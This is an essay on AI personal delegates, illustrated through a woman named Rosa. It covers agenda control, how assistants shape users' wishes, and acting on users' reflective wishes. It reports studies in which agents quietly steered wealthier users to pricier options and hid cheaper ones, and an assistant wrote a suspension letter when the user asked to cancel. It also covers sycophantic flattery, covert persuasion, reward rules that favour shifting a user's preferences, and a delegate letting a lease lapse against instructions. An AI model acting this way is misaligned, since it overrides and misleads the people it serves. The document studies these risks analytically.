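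The delegate starts with 6,000 possibilities, counting every flat, nurse, care home and moving date separately. Before it can search, it has to choose a question. "Where should Rosa live?" leads to a list of flats, while "Who should look after her father?" might lead to her brother. It also has to set limits, such as how much money Rosa should have left. She once said she wanted a cushion in the bank but never named a figure, so the delegate assumes $20,000. Her father could move into her spare room if she adapted the bathroom, but that would leave her with $18,000, so the delegate drops this option along with about 5,700 others. It would have kept the option if it had assumed $15,000.

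Three hundred possibilities are too many to read, so the delegate sorts them into three groups: Rosa moves, a nurse visits, or her father goes into a care home. "Moving" now covers both renting near him for three months and giving up her own flat, although only the first is easy to undo. The delegate then picks one example from each group. The nurse it picks comes from the agency with the best record and costs twice as much as a retired nurse on her father's street. In its summary, the delegate writes that nine in ten patients who transfer to the new clinic do as well as before, though it could have written, just as truthfully, that one in ten does worse. It lists the move first and recommends it.

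The delegate also writes the letters that carry out her decision. In an experiment with 360 people (Yang, 2026, *When History Overrides Intent*), some asked an assistant to cancel something and got a letter that only suspended it, because the assistant relied on what it had learned about them earlier. Of those people, 75% sent the letter. Most may have come to accept the suspension, but 11 still said they wanted to cancel.

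Each step in producing Rosa's page was necessary and defensible. Without the delegate, she might have considered only four possibilities, all suggested by her brother, so she may well have more choice than before. But her brother, her friends and an advert on the bus would each have left out different options. If one delegate does all the searching and leaves out the spare room, she is unlikely to hear about it from anyone else.

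### When the order decides

Agenda control is the power to influence a decision by choosing which options and facts reach the decider. The simplest way to use it is to leave an option out. Choosing the criteria for judging the options can also affect the decision. In an example from *Questions as cognitive filters* (2025), Alan judges the candidates on two issues, and John comes out best. Betty judges them on one of the same issues and one different issue, and finds no clear winner.

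The order of comparisons can also determine the result, even when every option is considered. Suppose the spare room returns to the list in place of the care home, and Rosa ranks the three options on each thing she cares about.

| Rosa's concern | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with her father | He moves in | She moves | Nurse |
| Her own job and friends | Nurse | He moves in | She moves |
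| His peace of mind | She moves | Nurse | He moves in |

The delegate shows her two options at a time, and she keeps whichever is better on two of the three concerns. She prefers having him move in to moving herself, moving herself to a nurse, and a nurse to having him move in, so her preferences form a circle. If she first compares the nurse with having him move in, she picks the nurse, then rejects the nurse in favor of moving herself. She always ends up with the option the delegate shows last, even though she makes both comparisons herself and the delegate tells her nothing false.

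If the three concerns were three voters, this would be a well-known paradox of majority voting. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that one person's preferences can also fail to form a single order. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed simple lotteries so that circular preferences could be the most common pattern, but researchers disagree about how often such preferences occur elsewhere. Rosa could also protect herself by looking at all three options together. She would see that counting concerns gives no winner, and she would have to ask how much each concern matters to her, which is most of the decision.

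Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to vote on which aircraft to own. They had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members still disagreed strongly about those. Their follow-up experiments indicated that the club's decision was not due to chance and that an agenda can influence a committee's choice in some circumstances, but did not establish how wide that range of circumstances is.

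### A model of lost agency in groups

Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (RAND, April 2026) treats agenda control as one of three ways groups of people could lose their say to AI. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. It describes a group by its decisive coalitions, the sets of members who can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members.

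In a council of five that votes by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. If two councillors retire and software takes over their work, any two of the remaining three can settle a vote, so fewer people decide, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. If the council instead gives two AI systems a vote each, which is AI enfranchisement, four of the seven members must agree, and only five of the 35 minimal coalitions consist entirely of people. Under the third route, AI agenda control, all five councillors keep their votes but an AI system chooses which plans they vote on, so counting who votes would show no change.

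In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and nobody outside it can affect any result. Who is inside matters, because a jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, which contains all twelve jurors. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux worries about the version in which AI systems are in control and people would get power back only if those systems chose to return it.

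He also says that the model concerns collective agency. If Rosa is treated as a coalition of one, she is decisive for her whole life, and the three measures would show no loss even if her delegate chose every option she saw. The measures are more useful if the delegate also counts as a member. Rosa moves only if the delegate lists the move and she approves it, so the two of them form the minimal coalition for that choice. The delegate is decisive alone for routine bookings, as Rosa is when she can add the spare room to the page herself and have the delegate arrange it. One could track how her decisions shift among these groups over the years, though a count would give her father's care the same weight as a dental appointment.

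### Agents that guessed what their users could afford

Agents already select options on grounds their users never mentioned. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 experiments on 13 AI models acting as personal agents. The agents recommended flights between Denver and Chicago, health insurance, or doctoral programmes in computer science. For each kind of purchase, the agents picked five options from the same 200 at the same prices. The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. In most conditions, the agents could look up a profile or read the user's email. The requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", gave no hint of income.

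Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users, though nobody had told them to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap between wealthier and poorer users, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. The gaps for GPT-5.5 were $92 and $122. Compared with recommendations made when the agents had no information about the user, flights averaged $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer users.

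This could be good service, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that richer travellers may prefer the more comfortable seat. It is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. The agents seldom mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else, and they usually didn't reveal that a cheaper flight existed.

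A firm price limit nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding financial information also removed most of the gap. Hiding other details usually didn't help, and when the researchers hid the user's job, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40%. They suspect the model then relied more on the remaining signs of wealth.

The users were imaginary and either clearly rich or clearly poor, which probably made wealth easier to detect than it would be in a real inbox. Each test was a single exchange, and the study measured what agents recommended, not what anyone bought or enjoyed. Still, it shows how an agent's hidden guess about wealth can lead it to give two people different lists for the same request. Each Alex could compare all five flights carefully without suspecting that the other had been shown different ones.

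A loyal delegate would heed the word "cheapest", but it would still have to guess at anything Rosa left unsaid, as it did with her cushion. The price limits worked because a number leaves less room for interpretation than a word. Rosa can set a price limit for a flight, but she would struggle to express the value of her father's company as a number.

### Ministers, boards and the people they answer to

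Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* why the person in charge may approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes. Suppose 5 of 50 flats would suit Rosa, and her delegate proposes a suitable one 90% of the time. If she can't tell which flats would suit her, picking a different one at random would give her only about a 10% chance of a good one, so she should approve the proposal however alert she is. On this account, rubber-stamping can be a sensible response to knowing less, as well as a result of tiredness or haste.

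Company boards often appear to approve whatever management proposes. For *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered 402 board and committee meetings and 1,422 decisions. Management gave directors more than one option on only 1% of the issues they discussed, and directors disagreed with the chief executive about 3% of the time.

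Yet the same boards asked for more information on 8% of issues and took an initiative of their own on another 8% or so. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive. In at least two cases, the board forced the chief executive out. An executive who knows this may drop a bad proposal before the meeting, so a low rate of disagreement could mean that the board is weak or that the executive fears it. The minutes don't show which, because they leave out private conversations. NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012) also covers only government-controlled companies in one country, with directors appointed by ministers.

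The history of European monarchs suggests that able ministers could not always make up for a weak king. *History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, examines more than 300 reigns in 13 European states, mostly between 1000 and 1800. Birth decided who took the throne, and generations of marriage between relatives made some heirs less able than others, more or less by chance. Abler rulers left their states larger and more urban where their power was largely unconstrained, but a ruler's ability made almost no difference where parliaments checked that power.

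Carlos II of Spain, who ruled until 1700, was so unwell from childhood that he could neither select his ministers nor keep them in power, according to a historian whom Ottinger and Voigtländer quote. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759, chose capable ministers, and Spain prospered. He didn't have to know more about trade than they did, as long as he could tell good ministers from bad ones and replace the bad ones.

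The study measured how well states did, not whether kings got their way, so it is only indirect evidence about real power. It also raises a worry about Rosa's delegate. If her life would go equally well whether her judgment was good or bad, the delegate could be protecting her from her mistakes, as a parliament protected a country from its king, but it could also be that her judgment no longer affects anything.

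Rosa can dismiss her delegate, as a board can dismiss an executive, but she is less able to judge whether she should. Many directors have run companies themselves, and kings heard about a minister's failures from his rivals. Rosa sees how her bookings turn out, but she will never see how life with her father in the spare room would have gone, and she can't tell a poor shortlist from a good one.

### What a truthful summary can tell her

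Rosa could ask for everything the delegate left out. It might then hand her all 6,000 possibilities and 40,000 pages of forecasts, which would be true but useless to her without a summary. The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) warns that fluent answers that omit doubts and reasoning can make users feel falsely certain. A loyal delegate could partly correct this by stating how unsure it is, but it would have more trouble conveying reasoning that Rosa could never follow.

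Some of the delegate's reasoning is beyond Rosa only because there is so much of it. She can't read all the forecasts, but she can pick any page and ask about it, as an auditor samples invoices. Other reasoning might use concepts she doesn't have and couldn't acquire, but a summary can still tell her a good deal. A ten-year-old whose parents are moving for tax reasons won't understand the tax, but she can have a sensible opinion about changing schools and losing the garden. Similarly, Rosa can choose between two possible lives without knowing how the delegate made its forecasts, as long as it describes those lives well.

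Rosa loses more when the delegate also summarises how it weighed the outcomes. Suppose it expects that moving would bring her a lonely first year and then a closeness to her father that she would treasure, while staying would bring an easier year and some lasting regret. "You would be better off moving" may be an honest summary, but it contains a judgment about how to weigh loneliness against regret, and Rosa might disagree with that judgment if she could see it. The delegate could instead tell her that moving is better unless a year with few friends would be harder for her to bear than having missed her father's last good months. She can answer that without following the forecasts, and her answer could change the recommendation.

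Some of the delegate's reasons may be impossible to translate in this way. An honest delegate would then say in its summary that it recommends the move for reasons she can't understand. She could reasonably accept, given its record, but she would be deciding to trust the delegate rather than choosing between the two cities.

Even where translation is possible, thousands of facts might reverse a recommendation, and the delegate must choose which few to mention. It will choose well if it already knows what would matter to Rosa, but people often find out what matters to them by coming across something they weren't looking for. If Rosa had seen the estimate for the bathroom, she might have said at once that she would gladly spend the money and that $18,000 was enough of a cushion.

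## How a delegate changes what its principal wants

Rosa's delegate chooses which options she sees, and after two years of daily conversation it may well have changed what she wants too. When she set it up, she told it she never wanted to leave her city. Since then it has helped her answer her father's letters, booked her visits to him and told her the news from his street. If she now wants to live near him, the delegate will faithfully serve a wish it helped to create.

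We normally judge whether an agent is loyal by comparing what it does with what its principal wants. This test becomes circular when the agent also affects what she wants, because it can pass either by doing as she wishes or by leading her to wish for what it does. Jan Kulveit's second doubt about personal representatives, that economic remedies ignore where human preferences come from, applies here. A more powerful delegate would get Rosa a better deal from a landlord, but it might also have more influence over whether she wanted the flat.

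Outside influences shape a principal's wishes even before she has a delegate. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from psychology and economics that people form many of their preferences by acting, talking and using tools. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat influence as unavoidable and ask which kinds are acceptable.

### Influence that nobody intends

The most obvious way for a delegate to change someone's wishes is to persuade her. Rosa asks why the move makes sense, and the delegate gives her a fuller explanation than most friends could. It may also flatter her, because developers often train AI models on people's ratings, which rewards answers that people like to hear. When Rosa grumbles that her brother leaves everything to her, the delegate agrees, and after fifty such replies she may want less to do with him.

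Habit changes what people want more slowly. Kanwal and Tran note that after choosing something, people often value it more and the rejected option less, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Each visit Rosa approves may therefore make her father matter a little more to her. The delegate also selects her experiences by booking visits for his good days, as any considerate person would, so she sees a biased sample of what living near him would be like.

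A delegate may also write its principal's letters. She signs one saying that she misses her father more every year, which had never occurred to her but seems true once she reads it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own views on policy issues.

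In each of these cases, the delegate changes Rosa as a side effect of helping her, even if it isn't trying to. A good friend would do most of the same things.

A delegate can also keep someone's wishes from changing when they should. Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant keeps a running average of what its user has valued, and conversation with it pulls her back towards that average. Meanwhile her circumstances drift, and experience pulls her towards the values that would suit them. In the simplest version, with one user and steady drift, her values end up trailing behind her circumstances by

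lag = (1/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*),

measured in steps of drift. Here *w* is how fast she learns from experience, *α* is how strongly the assistant influences her, and *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of her. With the model's default values (*w* = 0.05, *α* = *λ* = 0.1), she would be 20 steps behind without the assistant's influence and is 40 behind with it. An assistant that updated five times as fast would cut the lag to 24.

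The user has little reason to notice that her values are falling behind the ones that would suit her best. The gap between her values and the assistant's picture of them is always 1/*λ*, or 10 steps by default, however strongly it influences her. She keeps trusting the assistant because it seems to know her, even as both of them fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Rosa, for example, might go on living for her career because the delegate remembers how much it meant to her. The model rests on the debatable assumption that circumstances fix which values would suit a person best, and it was not fitted to data about real people.

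### Which version of the principal counts

Most training methods treat a person's preferences as a single fixed scoring rule, called a reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models a scoring rule that depends on the person's state of mind, and every action by the AI can change both that state of mind and the world. The same person can then score the same event differently at different times, so nobody can say which action is best without first deciding which of those scores count.

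In one example, a man named Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He gives the first one an AI system shows him a score of −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. A system that tries to maximize the total of these scores will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, even though it isn't designed to harm him.

Rosa's case is less extreme. Suppose her delegate can either leave her wishes as they are and serve them for the next ten years, or gradually lead her to want a life centred on her father. The scores below are invented.

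| Policy | By her present standards | By the standards she would have after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her wishes | 6 | 6 |
| Shift her wishes | 3 | 9 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for evaluating such policies. To apply them, suppose the scores build up evenly over the ten years, and Rosa's wishes change after the first year under the second policy. Suppose also that without a delegate, her wishes would stay the same and her life would score 6 by either standard.

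| Rule | Whose standards count | Keep | Shift | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those she has now | 6 | 3 | Keep |
| Final | Those she ends up with | 6 | 9 | Shift |
| Real-time | Those she has at each moment | 6 | 8.4 | Shift |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have at each moment without the delegate | 6 | 3 | Keep |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each moment, but the delegate may not alter how her wishes develop | 6 | Not allowed | Keep |
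| Myopic | Those she has now, for the next step (here a year) only | 0.6 | 0.3 | Keep |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | 6 | 3 or 9 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All of them: no standard may rate the policy below having no delegate | 6 and 6 | 3 and 9 | Keep |

The real-time score for shifting is 0.3 for the first year, judged by Rosa's old standards, plus 8.1 for the other nine years, judged by her new ones. Shifting wins under this rule as long as her wishes change within the first five years. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a simple class of cases. If a change would make a person sufficiently easier to satisfy, real-time scoring will favour changing her over a long enough period, and a delegate that expects to serve Rosa for life would be scored over a very long one.

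They argue that ordinary training already resembles the two rules that clearly favour changing what Rosa wants. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to the real-time rule, and the usual way of training language models on people's ratings of finished answers is close to the final rule.

The rules that favour keeping Rosa as she is have their own problems. A delegate that always served the wishes she had at twenty would hold her to them at fifty. Serving someone's present wishes can also change those wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his assistant helps him become one, he will hate it. By his original standards, the assistant should keep him writing poetry anyway.

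ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, forbids any policy that some version of Rosa would judge worse than having no delegate. This makes it seem the safest rule, but Carroll and colleagues admit that it may often allow only inaction, and Kanwal and Tran criticise it for this. With a superhuman delegate, it could also be too permissive. In the table, Rosa would do as well without a delegate. If her life without one would score only 2 by each standard, both policies would be better than having no delegate. Neither policy is better than the other by both standards, so the rule would permit either. A delegate could therefore change Rosa a great deal and still satisfy the rule, provided it did her enough good.

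A compromise between the two versions of Rosa doesn't settle the matter either. Tomašev and colleagues mention a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to add up the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If Rosa's present and later standards get equal weight, each policy scores 12 in total, so any choice between the policies depends entirely on the weights.

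Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either allow influence people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be useful. They also point out that different kinds of influence can get the same scores. Shifting Rosa's wishes might mean helping her get over an old resentment of her father, or wearing her down until she stopped objecting. Most people would welcome the first and condemn the second.

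Kanwal and Tran respond by limiting the process of change as well as scoring its results. In their sketch, an AI system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, but it may not create too much conflict among her short-term wants, goals and deeper values, or lead to a course of events that she rejects when she looks back at the end. Somebody still has to decide how much conflict or regret is too much.

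### Signs of influence in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made the first large-scale attempt to look for this kind of harm in everyday use. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

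Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe the forest is only scrubland. She might know what is there but not notice that she is being pressured to accept that economic needs should come first. Or she might want to protect the forest but, short of time, send a public comment drafted by the assistant that misstates her position. On this definition, losing a skill or deferring to someone else isn't disempowering in itself.

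The researchers used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They could seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. For example, a conversation had severe potential for distorted action if the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, they also looked for signs of actual harm, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

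| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

Severe potential was rare, but milder forms of each type appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with under 1% of those about software. Rosa's conversations about her father belong in the riskier group.

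Signs of actual harm appeared in only about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and in about a fiftieth of those with the same potential for distorted actions. The researchers must have missed some harm, because they saw each conversation on its own, and people who regret taking advice may never go back to say so. They detected no harm to value judgments, but this is the least reassuring result, because someone who has come to share the assistant's values has no reason to complain.

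Anthropic stresses in its summary that users were not passive victims. They asked what to do or write, and usually accepted the answer with little argument. In the most common pattern of distorted belief, the user looked for confirmation, the assistant gave it, and the user built on it. People who regretted sending messages the assistant had written said things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three types, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually gone wrong. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. A company that trained a delegate on Rosa's immediate approval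 could therefore reward it for conduct she would later regret.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use to represent human preferences during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. The model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged those answers. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why. The people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

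The three-part definition works best over short periods. A person's values are unlikely to change much during one conversation, so it makes sense to ask whether her actions fit them. After two years with a delegate, Rosa's values may have changed along with her actions. The two could then match, and the definition would count her as empowered.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and prepared in advance. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3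 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7p, while talking to an AI raised it by about 21p.

The advantage seems to come from how much the models can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims.

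This is awkward even for an honest delegate. In the policy experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, and a delegate that answers Rosa's questions fully will also give her a lot of information. Unlike the models, it could avoid arguing only one side, but it would still know far more than she could check.

The effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. But Rosa talks to her delegate every day, so it could renew an effect long before it faded.

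Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether repeated small doses of AI persuasion add up. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

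The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is roughly 1 percentage point in a vote and barely distinguishable from no effect. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the covert group. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

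These results count against the idea that a delegate could gradually change what its principal wants through passing remarks. They are weaker evidence about Rosa's case, because basic income seldom comes up in ordinary life, while her father comes up whenever the delegate reads his letters or arranges a visit. The researchers had also told the chatbot to argue with restraint, and it could only talk, whereas Rosa's delegate also arranges her experiences. Neither experiment measured what people wanted from their own lives, which may be harder to change than an opinion about a policy, or may change in different ways.

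### Telling good influence from bad

Teachers, therapists and friends change what people want, and Rosa would be worse off if nobody had ever changed her. To say what would be wrong with a delegate doing the same, we need a way to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence.

A delegate shouldn't influence Rosa in ways it would have to hide from her. Velez and colleagues note that auditors can detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot writes. But requiring openness wouldn't prevent the most powerful influence in their experiment, which came from a conversation in which people could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A loyal delegate may also be unable to tell Rosa which of its thousands of small choices changed her mind.

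Another approach is to let the delegate influence Rosa only by giving her reasons she can weigh. This would rule out flattery and scheduling visits only on her father's good days. It would protect her less well from a flood of arguments, since the accuracy of claims made little difference to how persuasive they were in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Reasons protect her only if bad ones would not have persuaded her. She could test this by asking the delegate to make its best case for staying where she is. If she agrees with whichever case she read last, its reasons have engaged her judgment no more than flattery would.

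Asking for reasons is also too strict. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't assess beforehand. Caring for her father through his last year might change Rosa in this way. No argument could fully show her in advance why she would come to value it, but it would be strange to call the change illegitimate for that reason.

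In the worked example, Rosa would be glad afterwards whether the delegate kept her wishes as they are or shifted them. She would look back and prefer 6 to 3 in the first case, and 9 to 6 in the second. Asking her later whether she is glad, as many people would, therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases. Kanwal and Tran make this test one of their limits on what an AI system may do, and Christman's test, which asks whether she would disown a wish after learning how it arose, is similar. Later regret is good evidence that something went wrong, as with the people who sent messages they didn't recognise as their own. Later approval is much weaker evidence that nothing did, because the influence may have produced it.

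Philosophers have long discussed a related problem, adaptive preferences, which are wishes that people adjust to fit what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences formed under inequality at face value. For example, a woman who has never had the chance of a career may sincerely say she doesn't want one.

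Rosa could adapt to her delegate in the same way. She no longer knows how to manage her treatment, and the clinic no longer answers the phone, so she might find it comfortable to conclude that she never cared about such things. She might be right, and adapting is often sensible. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational if the person endorses them on proper reflection. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming hasn't deceived himself. Rosa's case is more suspicious because delegation itself put the other option out of reach. She could test her preference by getting that option back for a while. If she had a month of coaching and a clinic that would talk to her, and still preferred to leave it all to the delegate, her preference would be less likely to be sour grapes.

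Under the last criterion, the delegate's influence is legitimate if it moves Rosa towards what she would conclude after thinking long and well, and illegitimate if it moves her away from that. This would allow the delegate to correct her mistakes but not to exploit them, whatever she said about it afterwards.

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai discussed a version of this idea as a defence against other people's AI systems. Christiano thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one, so a delegate as capable as the attacker's AI could warn its principal. Dai worried about an AI system that imitates an ordinary conversation about what is right while steering it towards a chosen conclusion. The principal and her delegate might both miss an error in its argument, because nobody knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning are reliable. If the delegate instead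 flagged anything a person wouldn't naturally say, it might screen out people who had honestly changed their minds.

Rosa's situation is harder in one respect, because the delegate influencing her would also be judging that influence. Another AI could check the delegate's work, but that AI would still have to know where good thinking would have led her. Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a definition of the ideal process of deliberation, and thought it was probably more accurate to see deliberation as something people do together. Rosa's conclusions after years of good conversation would therefore depend on whom she talked to, and for the past two years she has mostly talked to the delegate.

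## Acting on what the principal would want after reflection

Suppose Rosa tells her delegate to renew the lease on her flat for two years. The delegate expects that after six more months of thought she would wish she had stayed free to join her father. It could renew the lease as she asked, tell her what it expects, or let the lease lapse. If it let the lease lapse, it would disregard her instruction in order to serve her reflective wishes, meaning what she would want if she had fuller information and had thought longer and more clearly.

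People want a milder version of this from their helpers. If Rosa asks for the 9:40 train and the railway has cancelled it, she wants a seat on the next one. If she asks to renew the lease without knowing that the landlord plans to demolish the building, she doesn't want her delegate to simply renew it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

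Someone who knows where the diamond is could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, or hand him box B. They could also secretly move the diamond into box A so that he thinks he guessed right, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Any of the first four methods can get Fred the diamond, but only the first two let him correct his own choice. Rosa's delegate has the same range of methods, and the more it knows about what she would want, the less it needs her input to get it for her.

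### Ideal advisers

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton used an imaginary adviser to explain what it is for something to be good for a person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his body, mind and circumstances and no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

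Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want his ordinary self to want, not what he wants for himself, because Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty. Likewise, a fully informed Rosa would have no use for a trial month in her father's city, because she would already know how it would go, but she might well want the ordinary Rosa to have one. Railton was also explaining what is good for people, not who may act on it. Someone could accept his theory and still think that nobody should take the milk out of Lonnie's hand.

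Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence acting for all of humanity should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, so far as their wishes agreed. In the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he imagines people who know everything the AI knows and know themselves perfectly. A delegate with one principal wouldn't need to look for agreement between people, but it would still have to predict other people's behaviour. Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become by thinking alone in a padded cell, so Rosa's delegate would have to work out what her brother would say to her and how she would answer him.

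He suggested three rough measures of how far anyone can rely on such a prediction. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. Rosa would agree at once about the demolition. She might need a year of argument to agree that she should forgive her father, and she might find a still more distant wish incomprehensible. *Spread* is how much the prediction depends on things nobody can predict. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would resent both having moved and having stayed.

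Yudkowsky thought a human should act on a friend's predicted wishes only if the friend would readily agree, since people predict one another badly and too readily interfere for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky didn't apply this rule to a superintelligence. He wouldn't say a genie had helped Fred if it warned him that his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted. For distant wishes, he suggested giving more weight to a predicted "no" than to a predicted "yes", and he wanted the AI to leave the matter open when its predictions were too uncertain or the person's wishes too conflicted. Under these rules, Rosa's delegate might hold off from a step she would predictably regret, but it wouldn't steer her towards a life she couldn't see the point of.

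### Which reflective Rosa?

All this assumes that there is something definite Rosa would want. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare lives, the adviser must know what each is like to live, but some lives depend on not knowing certain things. If Rosa knows the date of her father's death, she can't know what it is like to care for him without knowing how long he has left. She could try the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect her experience of the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next and remembered them all at the end, she would still have to compare them from some standpoint, and it isn't clear which.

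Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. So much information would change Rosa's personality, and what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. The adviser might be someone Rosa wouldn't recognise or trust, and Rosati asked why such a person's opinion should settle what is good for her. A defender could require the adviser to keep Rosa's central concerns, but someone would then have to say which concerns were central, which is one of the things Rosa hoped to learn by reflecting.

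David Enoch asked in 2005 why we should look to a person's idealised desires rather than her actual ones. We trust an accurate watch over a broken one because the time doesn't depend on watches. If the best life for Rosa were likewise independent of her wishes, a better-informed Rosa would be more likely to find it. But theories like Railton's make her good depend on what she would want, so their defenders can't give this reason. They could answer that Rosa herself doesn't want to act on mistakes. That is a good answer when she is wrong about the demolition, but it helps less when she has all the facts and is still torn between her career and her father.

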